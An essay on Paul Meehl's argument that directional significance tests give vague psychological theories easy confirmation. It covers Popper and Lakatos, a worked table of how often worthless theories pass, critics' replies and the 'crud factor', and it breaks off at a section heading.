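# Meehl on Lakatosian defence and the easy confirmation of vague theories

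## Meehl's question and the ideas behind it

Philosophers of science have long argued over how much a successful prediction supports the theory behind it. In psychology, the question usually arises when a theory predicts that one group of people will score higher than another on some measure, and a researcher tests both groups and finds the predicted difference. How much more should anyone now believe the theory?

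The American psychologist and philosopher Paul Meehl (1920–2003) thought the answer was usually "hardly at all", and for 35 years he published on why and on what researchers could do about it. His argument uses some elementary statistics, a little logic, and the ideas of two philosophers of science, Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos.

### Meehl and his papers

Meehl belonged to the field he criticised. As Waller and Lilienfeld recount in *Paul Everett Meehl* (2005), he earned his doctorate at the University of Minnesota at 25 and taught there for the rest of his life, mostly in psychology but also in psychiatry, philosophy and law. He helped found the Minnesota Center for Philosophy of Science and was president of the American Psychological Association in 1962–63. Psychologists first knew him for a 1954 book comparing clinicians' judgement with statistical prediction and a 1955 article with Lee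 Cronbach on what makes a psychological test valid.

Meehl developed his argument about theories over several papers. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, set out the paradox that better experiments make tests harder for theories in physics to pass but easier for theories in psychology. He offered almost no remedy. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) that he had read the paper many times before he noticed the comparison with physics, although it is in italics in the first paragraph, and he doubts that most other readers noticed it. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, connected the statistical complaint to Popper's philosophy, added a gloomy account of how psychological theories end, and began to suggest stronger kinds of prediction. The first of two long papers from 1990, *Why Summaries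 of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, listed ten factors that distort the published evidence on weak theories. The other dealt with failed predictions. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a set of reading notes that takes its title from that second paper, quotes Meehl's central advice to defend a theory after a failure only if it already has "money in the bank".

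By 1997, Meehl wanted psychologists to replace significance tests with confidence intervals (ranges of values compatible with the data) and to measure the accuracy of their risky numerical predictions, according to the full title of a book chapter listed in the University of Minnesota's *All Publications of Paul E. Meehl*. In a long 2002 paper, he asked which criteria scientists use to appraise theories and why it is rational to use them. The paper continued a project he had begun ten years earlier in *Cliometric Metatheory*, to study scientific method from the historical record, much as an actuary studies deaths.

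### Theory, hypothesis and significance test

Suppose a psychologist believes that children who grow up among coloured vestments and stained glass learn to attend to colour more closely than other children. (Meehl suggested this in 1967 as a faint but conceivable influence.) This causal belief is a *substantive theory*. The psychologist derives from it the *statistical hypothesis* that, among all schoolchildren, those from liturgical denominations have a higher average score on a colour-naming test than the rest. The hypothesis concerns only one number, the difference between the two averages, and includes nothing about stained glass or attention.

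Nobody can test all schoolchildren, and the test measures each child imperfectly, so any two samples will differ somewhat by luck. Psychologists usually deal with this by running a significance test. They start from a *null hypothesis*, normally that the true difference is exactly zero, and calculate how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis were true. This probability is the p-value. If it falls below a threshold chosen in advance, called the *significance level* and usually set at 5% or 1%, they reject the null hypothesis and call the result statistically significant.

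Suppose the test counts how many colour patches a child can name in a minute, and children's scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10. The psychologist tests 100 children from each background, and the liturgical children average 52 while the others average 50. If there were no true difference, chance would produce a gap of two or more in that direction about 8% of the time. That is above 5%, so the psychologist can't reject the null hypothesis. If the psychologist instead tested 400 children from each background and found the same gap, chance would produce it only about 0.2% of the time, and the psychologist would reject the null hypothesis.

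A researcher who works this way can make two mistakes. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and the significance level caps how often that happens. Keeping a false null hypothesis is a Type II error. *Statistical power* is the probability of avoiding a Type II error when an effect of a given size exists. If the true gap is two patches, the study with 100 children per group has a power of about 41%, and the study with 400 has about 88%. Besides a larger sample, Meehl lists tighter control of outside influences and a better logical design as ways to raise power, which any methods teacher would recommend.

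The theory would be just as wrong if the liturgical children were worse at naming colours, so the null hypothesis should strictly cover that case as well as zero difference. Meehl explains that researchers can still calculate with zero because a true difference in the wrong direction would make the observed result even rarer, so the p-value for zero is the maximum.

All of this concerns the hypothesis, and whether the theory gains any support is a separate question. Meehl was still pressing it in a handout for a talk two weeks before his death. The handout, *Causal and inferential relations between substantive theory, statistical hypothesis, and observational data* (Meehl, 2003), split the reasoning into two steps. The statistician handles the step from observations to the statistical hypothesis, and the logician handles the step from that hypothesis to the theory. A p-value gives no information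 about the second step, yet a researcher who obtains p < .001 is apt to feel that the theory has received support of something like .999. Meehl granted in 1967 that no competent psychologist would defend that inference if asked, but he thought that researchers' confidence in the statistical result still raised their confidence in the theory.

The gap between a theory and the statistical hypothesis used to test it varies by field. Ronald Fisher, the statistician whose methods psychologists adopted, had great success with them in agronomy, and Meehl used a farming example to show why. A grower who wants to know whether potash raises the yield of corn spreads it on randomly chosen plots and finds that they yield more. Almost the only reasonable conclusion is that the potash raised the yield. But experimenters don't assign religious denominations at random. Denomination is correlated with social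 class, and class is correlated with vocabulary and with the wish to do well in front of a tester, either of which could raise a colour-naming score. So the statistical hypothesis can be true even if the theory about stained glass is worthless.

### Why a failure counts for more than a success

The theory predicts that the liturgical children have the higher average. If they do not, the psychologist can conclude that the theory is false. This form of argument, called *modus tollens*, is valid, meaning that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If the children do have the higher average and the psychologist concludes that the theory is true, the argument is invalid. This form is called *affirming the consequent*. Its premises can be true and its conclusion false because, as already noted, social class could produce the higher average even if the theory were false.

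Meehl complained in 1967 that behavioural scientists wrote as though successful and failed predictions carried equal weight, so that a theory with somewhat more successes than failures was in decent shape. He still thought successes were evidence for a theory. Every empirical science argues from successful predictions to theories, although such predictions never logically prove a theory. He wanted to know why some of these formally invalid arguments are so much better than others.

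Modus tollens also requires care, because a nonsignificant result does not show that the averages are equal. The smaller colour-naming study has 41% power to detect a true gap of two patches, so it would miss such a gap more often than it found one. A psychologist who dropped the theory because that study found no significant difference would be mistaking weak evidence for a refutation.

### Popper and Lakatos

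Popper answered that risk makes the difference, because a theory gains from passing a test that it could well have failed. On his view, scientists expose a theory to refutation and see whether it survives; they never establish it by piling up instances that agree with it. His model was the test of Einstein's theory of gravity during the eclipse of 29 May 1919. *Heads I win, tails you lose* (2015) recounts that the theory implied starlight just grazing the sun would bend by 1.75 seconds of arc. Astronomers could look for this effect only while the moon covered the sun's glare. They might have found no bending, which would have put the theory in serious trouble.

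Meehl made the point with an imaginary theory of the weather. If the theory predicts that it will rain sometime next April, and it does, nobody is impressed. Nobody will care much either if it correctly predicts more rain in April than in May, however small the p-value. A correct forecast of rain on exactly seven days might be mildly surprising, though it could be luck. Correctly naming the seven days would be more impressive, and if the theory also gets the rainfall roughly right, such as 1.7 inches on the 4th and 2.3 on the 9th, it deserves serious attention. The prediction that liturgical children will score higher is near the bottom of this scale, next to "more rain in April than in May".

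Bayesians, who treat scientific inference as the updating of probabilities, reject much of Popper's philosophy, but they agree with him that a theory's predicted result should be improbable apart from the theory, because a theory gains the most support from a result that was otherwise unlikely. Meehl adds that working chemists and biologists with no interest in either school would call this common sense. Objections to the rest of Popper's philosophy therefore don't undermine this part of Meehl's case.

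Lakatos, a younger philosopher in Popper's circle, accepted the importance of risk but denied that scientists do, or should, drop a theory after one failed prediction. A theory yields no prediction by itself. To link stained glass to test scores, the psychologist must also assume that the test measures attention to colour, that children listed under a denomination actually go to church, and that nothing else is systematically pushing their scores down. These assumptions are called *auxiliaries*, and the last is the *ceteris paribus clause*. If the liturgical children fail to score higher, we can conclude that the theory or at least one auxiliary is false, but not which.

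Lakatos described how scientists use this freedom. They leave the central claims of a theory, its *hard core*, alone and change the assumptions around it, the *protective belt*, to account for the failure. Gelman gives the standard example from astronomy. When the planets did not move as predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed another planet, Neptune. Meehl called this strategy a *Lakatosian defence*. It succeeded in Neptune's case, but the psychologist with the disappointing colour scores can also use it, by declaring the test a poor one, and can do so again after each later study. In much of his later work, Meehl tried to distinguish the two cases.

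Some critics doubted that Meehl could follow both philosophers. Hayes (2004), in *Falsification and the protective belt surrounding entity-postulating theories*, called the 1978 article a contradiction because, in his reading, Meehl saw what was wrong with falsification, recommended verification in its place, and went on calling it falsification. Meehl had anticipated the difficulty. A researcher who announces in advance that a success will count for the theory, while a failure may count only against the auxiliaries, does seem to be playing "heads I win, tails you lose". Meehl replied that the asymmetry is reasonable for a precise numerical prediction. If theory and auxiliaries were both badly wrong, their errors would have to cancel almost exactly to give the right number, which would be a very strange coincidence. The reply is good as far as it goes, but it doesn't help the stained-glass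 theory, because errors can produce a difference with the right sign without balancing so closely.

### Corroboration and verisimilitude

*Corroboration* is the support a theory gains by passing a test that it was likely to fail if false. It depends on what researchers have done and found, so it changes as they do more. *Verisimilitude* is how close the theory is to the truth, whatever the evidence for it. If the stained-glass theory were nearly right but nobody had tested it, it would have high verisimilitude and no corroboration. A theory far from the truth can also gain corroboration by passing tests through luck. Meehl insisted that verisimilitude depends on how the world is, and that no one should confuse it with evidence, plausibility or belief.

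*Appraising and Amending Theories* retells Meehl's example of a newspaper report of a car accident. If the report gets everything right except one driver's middle name, no sensible reader would call it false. If it gets the driver's name and the street wrong, it is less accurate, but it is still right that there was an accident. Theories can also be partly right, and they have more parts to get wrong, such as which entities exist, how they are related, and how strong the relations are. Current physics of the sun probably contains errors, but it is much nearer the truth than the ancient view that the sun is a lump of glowing iron.

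Nearness to the truth is easier to illustrate than to define. Popper proposed an exact definition. According to Agassi (1981), Pavel Tichý and David Miller refuted it, and Popper accepted the refutation but kept the general idea. Meehl took a similar view. He wrote that logicians had not produced an adequate account, but that few reflective psychologists would doubt that they needed some such notion.

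Meehl suspected that all theories, taken literally, are false. If so, asking whether a theory is true is a waste of time, and enough testing will eventually refute any theory. Researchers can usefully ask instead whether a theory is close enough to the truth to be worth repairing. They have to infer this from the theory's corroboration, which is the only evidence they have, and the inference can be wrong.

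### Theories that fade away

Meehl wrote in 1978 that theories in the developed sciences tend either to become part of established knowledge or to be refuted by the facts. He saw a different pattern in the "soft" areas of psychology, by which he meant chiefly clinical, counselling, social and personality psychology. A new theory arouses enthusiasm, and researchers apply it widely. Negative results and failed replications then accumulate, and the theory's supporters explain them away one at a time. Eventually people lose interest, and the theory fades away without having been refuted.

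Meehl's first example was "level of aspiration", the standard that people set for their own performance. When he was a student, around 1940, the journals were full of articles on it. By the 1970s the textbooks he consulted mentioned it in a sentence or two or left it out. No one had refuted the idea or built it into anything larger. His other example was the "risky shift", the claim that groups take bigger risks than individuals do. He quoted Dorwin Cartwright, who reviewed 196 papers from the 1960s and concluded that after ten years of research the original problem remained unsolved.

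Two cases do not establish a pattern across several fields. Meehl thought that psychologists who knew the history of other sciences would not dispute the pattern, and he may have been right, but he did not count theories and record what became of them. In a footnote to the 1967 paper, he called his comments on the psychological literature "admittedly impressionistic" and listed his honours and more than 70 publications so that philosophers would not dismiss his complaint as sour grapes. In 1990 he acknowledged that a minority believed psychology's findings replicate at least as well as those of chemistry or astronomy.

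The cause is more contentious than the pattern. Meehl listed twenty features of human psychology that make it hard to study scientifically, including the effect of chance events on people's lives and the fact that some of the most decisive experiments would be unethical. He blamed significance testing only in part, but called the reliance on it "one of the worst things that ever happened in the history of psychology". In support, he named five traditions in clinical psychology that he expected to last, among them behaviour genetics, psychometric testing and psychoanalysis, and observed that all five had developed with hardly any significance tests. This is suggestive at best, because he chose the list himself, and Freud and Binet were at work before Fisher's methods existed. Serlin and Lapsley's *Rationality in Psychological Research* treated the 1967 and 1978 papers together as a challenge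 to the rationality of psychological inquiry.

Meehl returned to the question in 1990, after reading a review of the research on an old friend's theory of personality. The evidence was plentiful, and the reviewer seemed to him scrupulously fair. Yet he could not tell whether the theory was refuted, well corroborated or somewhere in between, or whether it was worth continuing to patch. When he asked his colleagues, they said that reviews often left them just as unsure.

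## Working out how often a worthless theory would pass

A literature review of the kind that baffled Meehl's colleagues is largely a tally of successful and failed predictions. To interpret the tally, we need to know how often a worthless theory's predictions would succeed. A worthless theory, in Meehl's sense, has no verisimilitude at all, so its predictions match the facts only by coincidence. He argued in 1967 that such a theory's success rate is much higher than the 5% most people would first guess from the usual significance level, and that it climbs towards 50% as researchers improve their studies.

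### The two urns

Meehl's first premise is that two groups of people almost never have exactly the same average on anything. A child's speed at naming colours, for example, depends on many influences. For the children of two religious denominations to have identical averages, every influence would have to be equal in both groups, or the differences would have to cancel out exactly. Meehl thought no psychologist or statistician would give that more than a negligible chance. As evidence, he cited a survey of more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors that he and a colleague were analysing, in which 91% of the pairings among 45 miscellaneous variables showed a statistically significant relationship.

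The premise is less secure for randomised experiments like the potash trial, because only chance and the treatment can make the groups differ, and some treatments might do nothing. Meehl allowed sceptical readers to apply his argument only to non-randomised studies. He applied it to experiments too, reasoning that nearly any stimulus has some effect on arousal or attention, which in turn affect nearly any performance. He cited findings that a faint smell of peppermint helps people recall nonsense syllables they memorised in its presence, and that people solve problems slightly worse in a messy room. Such findings show that small effects are common, but not that every treatment has one.

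The next step is a thought experiment with two urns. One contains a counter for every possible theory in some area of psychology, and the other contains a counter for every possible experiment. We draw one of each. The theory might be about how animals learn from rewards, and the experiment might compare people who memorise syllables while squeezing a hand grip with people who only memorise them. We toss a coin to decide which group to call "experimental", and declare, for no reason, that the theory predicts a higher score for that group. Since the true difference between the groups is not zero, the prediction has the right sign half the time.

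A real study can miss a true difference, so a worthless theory passes less than half the time. Misses become rarer as power rises and would disappear with perfect power, so the chance of a significant result in the predicted direction approaches one half, "even if the theory is totally without merit".

Meehl compared this with a meteorologist whose theory correctly predicts rain on 17 April, in a place where it rains on half the days in April. Nobody would think much of the theory, and a better rain gauge would not make its success more impressive. An arbitrary forecast of rain would succeed somewhat less than half the time with a crude gauge that missed light drizzle, and exactly half the time with a perfect one.

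David Lykken, the colleague who worked on the Minnesota survey, arrived at the same 50–50 odds in *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research* (1968) and applied them to a published study. A psychologist named Sapolsky had proposed that some psychiatric patients unconsciously believe that women conceive through the mouth and give birth through the anus. These patients should be prone to eating disorders. They should also tend to see frogs in Rorschach inkblots, because frogs excrete and reproduce through a single opening, the cloaca. Of the 31 patients who saw frogs, 19 had eating disorders, compared with 5 of the 31 who did not see frogs, a highly significant difference.

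Lykken asked 20 colleagues, most of them clinicians, how probable they thought the theory was before and after hearing this result. The median answer was 1% both times. They found it easier to believe that something else linked the two symptoms. Squeamish people, for instance, might be more likely both to see frogs and to have trouble eating. Lykken was alarmed that journal editors and their readers disagreed so sharply about the value of such a result, and he sided with the readers.

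### Why physics is different

In physics, the number under test is usually the theory's own prediction. The eclipse test checked whether the measured bending differed from 1.75 seconds of arc by more than the error of measurement. The predicted value serves as the null hypothesis, so a significant difference counts against the theory. Better instruments reduce the error, leaving fewer wrong values compatible with the observations. A worthless theory that happened to predict 1.4 might pass a crude test, but it would have little chance of passing a precise one.

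Better methods therefore make it harder for the physicist's theory to pass and easier for the psychologist's, but Meehl did not blame psychologists for this. Most of their theories were not developed enough to yield numbers, and he thought it unrealistic to force numbers out of them prematurely. Lykken noted that experimenters in the natural sciences also have tighter control and study simpler variables, so unexplained correlations are often too small to produce false successes.

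Serlin and Lapsley accepted the contrast but thought Meehl had made physics look better than it is. They argued that no theory is exactly right, so a physicist with perfect instruments would always find a discrepancy, just as a psychologist with an unlimited sample would always find a difference. They were right that both could know the result of the significance test in advance, and they recommended that both fields decide beforehand how close is close enough. But the inevitable result counts against the physicist's theory, whereas it counts in favour of the psychologist's theory half the time, however bad that theory is.

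### A worked table

How quickly does the chance approach one half? Suppose that every true difference in some field is 0.2 standard deviations, and that a worthless theory gets the sign right half the time. Researchers use a one-sided 5% test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. With *n* people in each group, chance scatters the observed difference around the true one with a typical error (the *standard error*, SE) of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. The observed difference is significant if it is at least 1.645 standard errors in the predicted direction. The chance that a worthless theory passes is then

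½ × P(Z > 1.645 − 0.2/SE) + ½ × P(Z > 1.645 + 0.2/SE),

where Z is a random number from the standard bell curve. The first half of the sum covers theories with the right sign and the second half covers theories with the wrong one. With 100 people per group, the standard error is 0.141. Theories with the right sign pass 40.9% of the time, theories with the wrong sign pass 0.1% of the time, and the average is just over 20%.

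If a worthless theory predicts a difference chosen at random between −1 and +1 standard deviations, it survives a two-sided 5% test when the observed difference falls within 1.96 standard errors of the prediction. With 100 people per group, the standard error is 0.141 standard deviations, so the surviving predictions lie in a band 2 × 1.96 × 0.141 = 0.55 wide. The whole range is 2 wide, so about 28% of such predictions survive.

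The table also gives results for correct theories. A correct directional theory always predicts the right sign, and a correct point prediction equals the true difference.

| People per group | Worthless directional theory passes | Correct directional theory passes | Worthless point prediction survives | Correct point prediction survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 16% | 62% | 95% |
| 100 | 20% | 41% | 28% | 95% |
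| 1,000 | 50% | almost 100% | 9% | 95% |

The calculation simplifies a lot. In a real field, true differences vary in size, and a field full of tiny ones would need far larger samples to get near 50%. The bell curve is an approximation for groups of 20. The band of surviving numbers can extend past the end of the range, and correcting for this lowers the 62% to about 59%. The range from −1 to +1 is also a choice, and a range twice as wide would roughly halve the survival rates for point predictions. None of this changes the direction in which the columns for worthless theories move.

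In the table, a worthless directional theory passes only 8% of the time with 20 people per group, while a worthless point prediction survives 62% of the time. But a directional test this small is hard for every theory, including the correct one. To judge what a success is worth, we should ask how many times more probable it is if the theory is correct than if it is worthless, which statisticians call the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is about 2 for the directional prediction at all three sample sizes, while for the point prediction it rises from about 1.5 to 3.4 and then to 11.

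On these assumptions, a directional success roughly doubles the odds that a theory is correct, whatever the size of the study, so Meehl's claim that better experiments yield "progressively weaker" corroboration in psychology is not quite right. It does hold if a correct theory produces a larger effect than the background differences do. For example, a correct theory with an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, in a field where the background differences are 0.2, passes 47% of the time with 20 people per group, 97% with 100 and practically always with 1,000. The likelihood ratio falls from nearly 6 to nearly 5 and then to 2.

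A small study needs a large observed difference to reach significance, at least 0.52 standard deviations with 20 people per group, and a background difference of 0.2 seldom produces one that large. With 1,000 people per group, 0.07 is enough. So a significant result from a small study gives some information about the size of the difference that one from a large study does not. A researcher with a large study has a much better estimate of the size, but discards it by reporting only that the result was significant and in the right direction.

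A likelihood ratio of 2 would raise a probability of 1% to about 2%. Judging only by the direction of the frog result, Lykken's colleagues were nearly right not to change their estimates.

Meehl and Lykken each estimated how often a worthless theory would pass in studies of realistic size. Lykken supposed that variables with nothing to do with each other typically have a correlation of about 0.20, positive or negative. With 100 people, a false theory then has about a one in four chance of a significant result in the direction it predicts. Meehl supposed in 1990 that the average correlation in a field was 0.30. If a researcher splits people at the middle of one variable, the two halves will then differ by about 0.48 standard deviations on another. Meehl looked through journals in clinical, abnormal and social psychology and found a median of about 37 people per group, which gives a power of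 64%. A worthless theory predicts the right direction only half the time, so it passes about one time in three, six or seven times as often as the 5% that researchers have in mind. With an average correlation of 0.40, it passes 43% of the time. These figures are reliable only if the assumed correlations are about right.

### Is the random pairing legitimate?

Scientists don't actually draw theories from urns, and several critics objected to the model. Keuth (1973) called Meehl's result baseless in *On Prior Probabilities of Rejecting Statistical Hypotheses*. He argued that we can't work out how often a test will reject a hypothesis without first knowing how probable the hypothesis and each of its alternatives are, which we don't know.

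Meehl had tried to forestall the objection in 1967. He expected critics to accuse him of relying on the Principle of Insufficient Reason, a disputed rule that assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to prefer one. But the probability of one half came from his tossing a coin to decide which group to call experimental, and he had assumed nothing about how large the true differences are or how they are distributed. This answer seems sufficient for the limit, because if true differences are never zero, a random guess at the sign is right half the time, whatever their sizes.

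Keuth's point does apply to studies with less than perfect power. The 8% and 20% in the table depend on the assumption that all true differences are 0.2, and the figures for point predictions depend on the range. Meehl acknowledged in 1967 that he could not say how much missed differences would reduce the success rate without making such assumptions, and in 1990 he made them explicitly.

By then Meehl was answering another complaint, that nobody can define the population of all theories and all pairs of variables, so it makes no sense to give probabilities for random draws from it. He agreed that the population is vague but replied that the 5% significance level has the same defect. It describes how often researchers would wrongly find an effect over an endless run of experiments in which there was none, and nobody can list those experiments either. A psychologist who relies on significance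 tests therefore can't use the vagueness as an objection. That reply doesn't answer someone who rejects significance tests too, but Meehl also compared his model to calculating the odds of a poker hand. We can ask what would happen if someone chose predictions at random, even if we don't believe anyone does.

Serlin and Lapsley objected that psychologists deduce the predicted direction from the theory, and that no theory is totally without merit, so Meehl's example describes "a totally imaginary case". But to find out whether a theory has merit, we have to know what would happen if it had none. A drug trial includes a placebo group for the same reason, even though the investigators hope that the drug works. Serlin and Lapsley take for granted that every theory has some merit, which is part of what the test should establish.

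They are right that directions aren't random. Meehl agreed, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that the random model makes worthless theories look less successful than they would be in practice. Desirable qualities tend to go together. Most tests of ability are positively correlated, and so are many measures of social competence. A psychologist with a worthless theory about two ability tests would almost never predict that people who do well on one do badly on the other. The psychologist would get the sign right from ordinary knowledge, but the theory would get the credit. Meehl called this the "bubba factor", a name he borrowed from his friend, the social psychologist Leon Festinger. Because of it, halving the power, as Meehl did to reach one in three, is too large a reduction by an unknown amount.

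A directional prediction that goes against common sense can be a fairly serious test, so passing it can count in a theory's favour. Suppose that 80% of the correlations between ability tests in a collection are positive. In a large enough study, a worthless theory that predicts a positive correlation will be right about 80% of the time, while one that predicts a negative correlation will be right only about 20% of the time. The figure of one half therefore fits best when nobody had any prior idea of the sign.

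### Is the significance test at fault?

Meehl's paper is famous as an attack on significance testing, but both halves of the table use significance tests, and the tests work as they should in each. With 1,000 people per group, they nearly always detect the true difference of 0.2, and they reject most of the wrong predicted values. The results diverge because one theory predicts only a sign and the other predicts a value. Leventhal (1994), in *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox*, blamed the weak support on the directional prediction, not the test, and the one solution he kept was to have a theory make many directional predictions. Serlin and Lapsley had read Meehl the same way, as objecting to what psychologists infer about theories from statistical information and not to the statistics themselves. Meehl's 1967 argument supports this narrower complaint better than it supports the sweeping condemnation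 of significance testing that he published in 1978.

It also means psychologists can't escape the problem just by switching to another test. Directional predictions also remain the norm. In *The power of directional predictions in psychology*, Trafimow (2023) wrote that they make up the vast majority of empirical hypotheses in the social sciences, whereas physical scientists more often predict a point or a narrow interval.

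*Losing Sight of the Sign*, a post on the Replicability-Index blog, offers another defence of significance tests. According to the post, the complaint that a rejected null hypothesis tells us little applies mainly to studies with several groups, where psychologists often use the F-test. This test squares the differences and so discards their signs, which means a significant F shows only that the groups differ somewhere. With just two groups, a researcher who rejects the null hypothesis can learn the sign by checking which average is higher. This is correct, and the sign is often worth knowing, for example when a clinic wants to know whether a treatment helps or harms. But Meehl had already assumed that psychologists test the sign. In his two-urn model they test it perfectly, and a worthless theory still passes half the time.

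The post then suggests that confidence intervals solve these problems, because an interval gives the sign, the size and the uncertainty together. Suppose a study with 1,000 people per group finds a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.29. With 20 people per group, it would have run from about −0.42 to 0.82, so the larger study estimates the difference much more precisely. But if the stained-glass theory predicts only that liturgical children will score higher, every value from 0.11 to 0.29 fits that prediction equally well, and so would every value from 0.81 to 0.99. In the terms of Meehl's 2003 handout, the interval strengthens the step from the observations to the statistical hypothesis but leaves the step from there to the theory as weak as before.

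The interval becomes useful once the theory predicts more than the sign of the difference. Serlin and Lapsley wanted researchers to state in advance how large a difference would be good enough. If the psychologist had said at least 0.3, the interval from 0.11 to 0.29 would count against the theory. With large enough samples, every worthless theory in the table would also fail that test, because all the background differences are 0.2. A field in which half the background differences exceeded 0.3 would need a higher minimum, and the psychologist would have to know that before choosing one.

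### Gelman's rereading

Andrew Gelman draws a wider lesson from the contrast with physics in his January 2026 post, *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*. Physicists learn something when they have enough data to refute a model they care about, as careful observation refuted Copernicus's circular orbits. Gelman writes that psychologists who reject a null hypothesis nobody believed learn only that they now have enough data to estimate a bigger model. He thinks he missed Meehl's point for so long partly because he had trained in physics and already took for granted that a test is meant to find what is wrong with a model one likes.

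More data narrow confidence intervals in psychology as well as in physics, so one reader asked whether the paradox would survive a switch to them. Another reader answered that the strength of a test depends on how much the prediction excludes. If the theory allows every value except zero, an interval of any width will contain some value that the theory allows. If the theory predicts a positive correlation, more data can make the test stronger, because they are more likely to expose a correlation that is really negative. But this reader added that the test is strong only if a negative correlation was a serious possibility. In the example of the ability tests, hardly anyone expected a negative correlation, so a positive one proves little.

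Someone else suspected Meehl of conflating better instruments with larger samples. Both raise statistical power in the same way, because the result of a t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, depends on the size of the difference relative to the noise in the scores and on the number of people. Yet some improvements do more than raise power. If the psychologist compares only children of the same social class, class can no longer explain why the liturgical children score higher, so a success tells us more. Meehl's argument still applies in part, because class was only one of many influences that could have produced a difference, and the others remain.

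One reader also objected to the first premise, pointing out that a difference of exactly zero is not always a straw man. Physicists go to great expense to check whether a particle and its antiparticle have precisely the same mass, because a basic symmetry in their theory requires the masses to be equal and any difference would refute it. The reply was that this example supports Meehl, because the physicists' theory predicts zero, while most theories in psychology predict a difference other than zero.

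Gelman thinks researchers should build the best model they can, knowing that it is imperfect, and collect data until they can build a better one. He does not conclude that psychologists should imitate physicists. Social scientists' strong models, such as the median voter theorem in political science and prospect theory in the study of decisions, seem to him gross oversimplifications that help people think but that nobody expects to fit. When a reader, Zach, asked why psychologists shouldn't test strong models, Gelman answered that too much goes on in a person's head for such models to work.

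Gelman's advice is closer to Meehl's view than it sounds. The researcher still tests a favoured model in ways it could fail and learns from the failures, which is what Meehl admired in physics. The researcher gives up only the hope that the model will turn out to be exactly right. The advice does require a model definite enough for its failures to be informative, and a theory that predicts only the sign of an effect does not provide such a model.

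Another reader thought that parts of psychology already had such models, and named research on perception, memory and rapid decisions. Researchers in these fields study a few people intensively under tight control. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published his work on memory in 1885, tested only himself, using nonsense syllables, and later researchers have kept finding the same curve of forgetting. But this approach gives the models a narrow scope. The same reader would trust them to predict whether someone will recognise a patch of colour from earlier in an experiment, but not whether a face on the bus will remind a passenger of a childhood holiday.

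## Estimating how much everything correlates with everything

Lykken estimated that a worthless theory passes one time in four, and Meehl estimated one time in three. Both estimates depend on how strongly unrelated variables typically correlate. Lykken assumed a correlation of 0.20 and Meehl 0.30. If the typical correlation in some field were only 0.02, a worthless theory would pass an ordinary study only slightly more often than the 5% set by the significance level. So to judge how much a successful directional prediction supports a theory, we need to know how large these background correlations are. Lykken called them "ambient correlational noise". Meehl called them the *crud factor*, and most later writers use his term.

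### Real correlations with real causes

Background correlations have causes. Meehl pointed out that every trait depends on a long list of influences from a person's genes and life history, and that these influences correlate with one another. Two traits that share even a few of them will therefore correlate too. Groups differ for similar reasons. Even if boys and girls were equal, on average, in everything that affects colour naming, their average scores would differ if vocabulary, say, mattered slightly more for one sex. Someone who knew all the causes could explain every such correlation, but nobody does, so a researcher can mistake almost any of them for support for a theory that predicts only "a positive correlation".

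A larger sample measures a background correlation more precisely but does not remove it. If two variables have a true correlation of 0.10, a study of 100 people gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.29, so the researcher can't tell whether the variables are correlated. With 10,000 people, the interval shrinks to about 0.08 to 0.12. The correlation would then be significant even at a level of one in a million, so a stricter significance level would not rule it out either.

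Suppose the liturgical children in the stained-glass study score higher because of their social class. A psychologist who rejects the null hypothesis makes no statistical error, because the two averages really do differ. The mistake is to then count the difference as support for the theory. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) calls this a theoretical false positive rather than a statistical one. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) makes the same distinction and quotes a definition from Orben and Lakens's *Crud (Re)Defined* (2020), in which causal links among all variables produce "real nonzero correlations between all variables in any given data set".

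### The Minnesota students and the MMPI

In 1966, the University of Minnesota's counselling bureau gave a questionnaire to 57,000 high-school seniors across the state. Meehl and Lykken analysed the answers but never published the study, and Meehl summarised it in 1990. (His slightly different figures from 1967 came from the same project while the analysis was still under way.)

They first took 15 variables, such as father's occupation, number of siblings, birth order, religious preference and whether the student liked school. For each pair, they counted how many students gave each combination of answers and tested whether the two variables were related. All 105 pairs gave a significant result. They then split two of the variables, leisure activities and school organisations, into separate yes-or-no items such as cooking, acting and membership of a political club. That made 45 variables and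 990 pairs, of which more than 900 (92%) were significant. If no two variables had been related, about 50 pairs would have been significant by chance. The median variable was significantly related to 41 of the other 44. Meehl reported in 1967 that most of the nonsignificant pairs involved a few variables that were unreliable or arbitrarily grouped.

Some of the links are easy to explain, but others are baffling. An only child was nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist. Baptists were nearly twice as likely as Episcopalians to plan to become receptionists. Even branches of the same denomination differed. Among Missouri Synod Lutherans, 67% played an instrument or sang, compared with 58% in another Lutheran body. Meehl remarked that anyone who matched theories to these pairs of variables at random would get an impressive number of confirmations.

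But the 92% doesn't measure how strong the links were. With 57,000 people, a correlation can be statistically significant even if it is below 0.01. The examples are more informative. Among Baptists, 83% said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of Lutherans. If the groups being compared were equal in size, that difference would correspond to a correlation of about 0.17, and the musical difference between the Lutheran branches to one of about 0.09. Meehl and Lykken presumably picked striking examples, so the typical correlation was probably smaller.

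Meehl's other example was the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire of 550 statements about the person filling it in. Only 60 of them belong to the scale meant to measure masculinity and femininity. But in a Mayo Clinic sample of about 25,000 people of each sex, men and women differed significantly on 507, including "My hands and feet are usually warm enough" and "I think Lincoln was greater than Washington". Meehl invited readers to guess which answers were the feminine ones. This sample was also large enough to detect a gap of less than one percentage point, but the differences on the dozen items he listed ranged from a few points to more than 30.

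### From a background correlation to one chance in three

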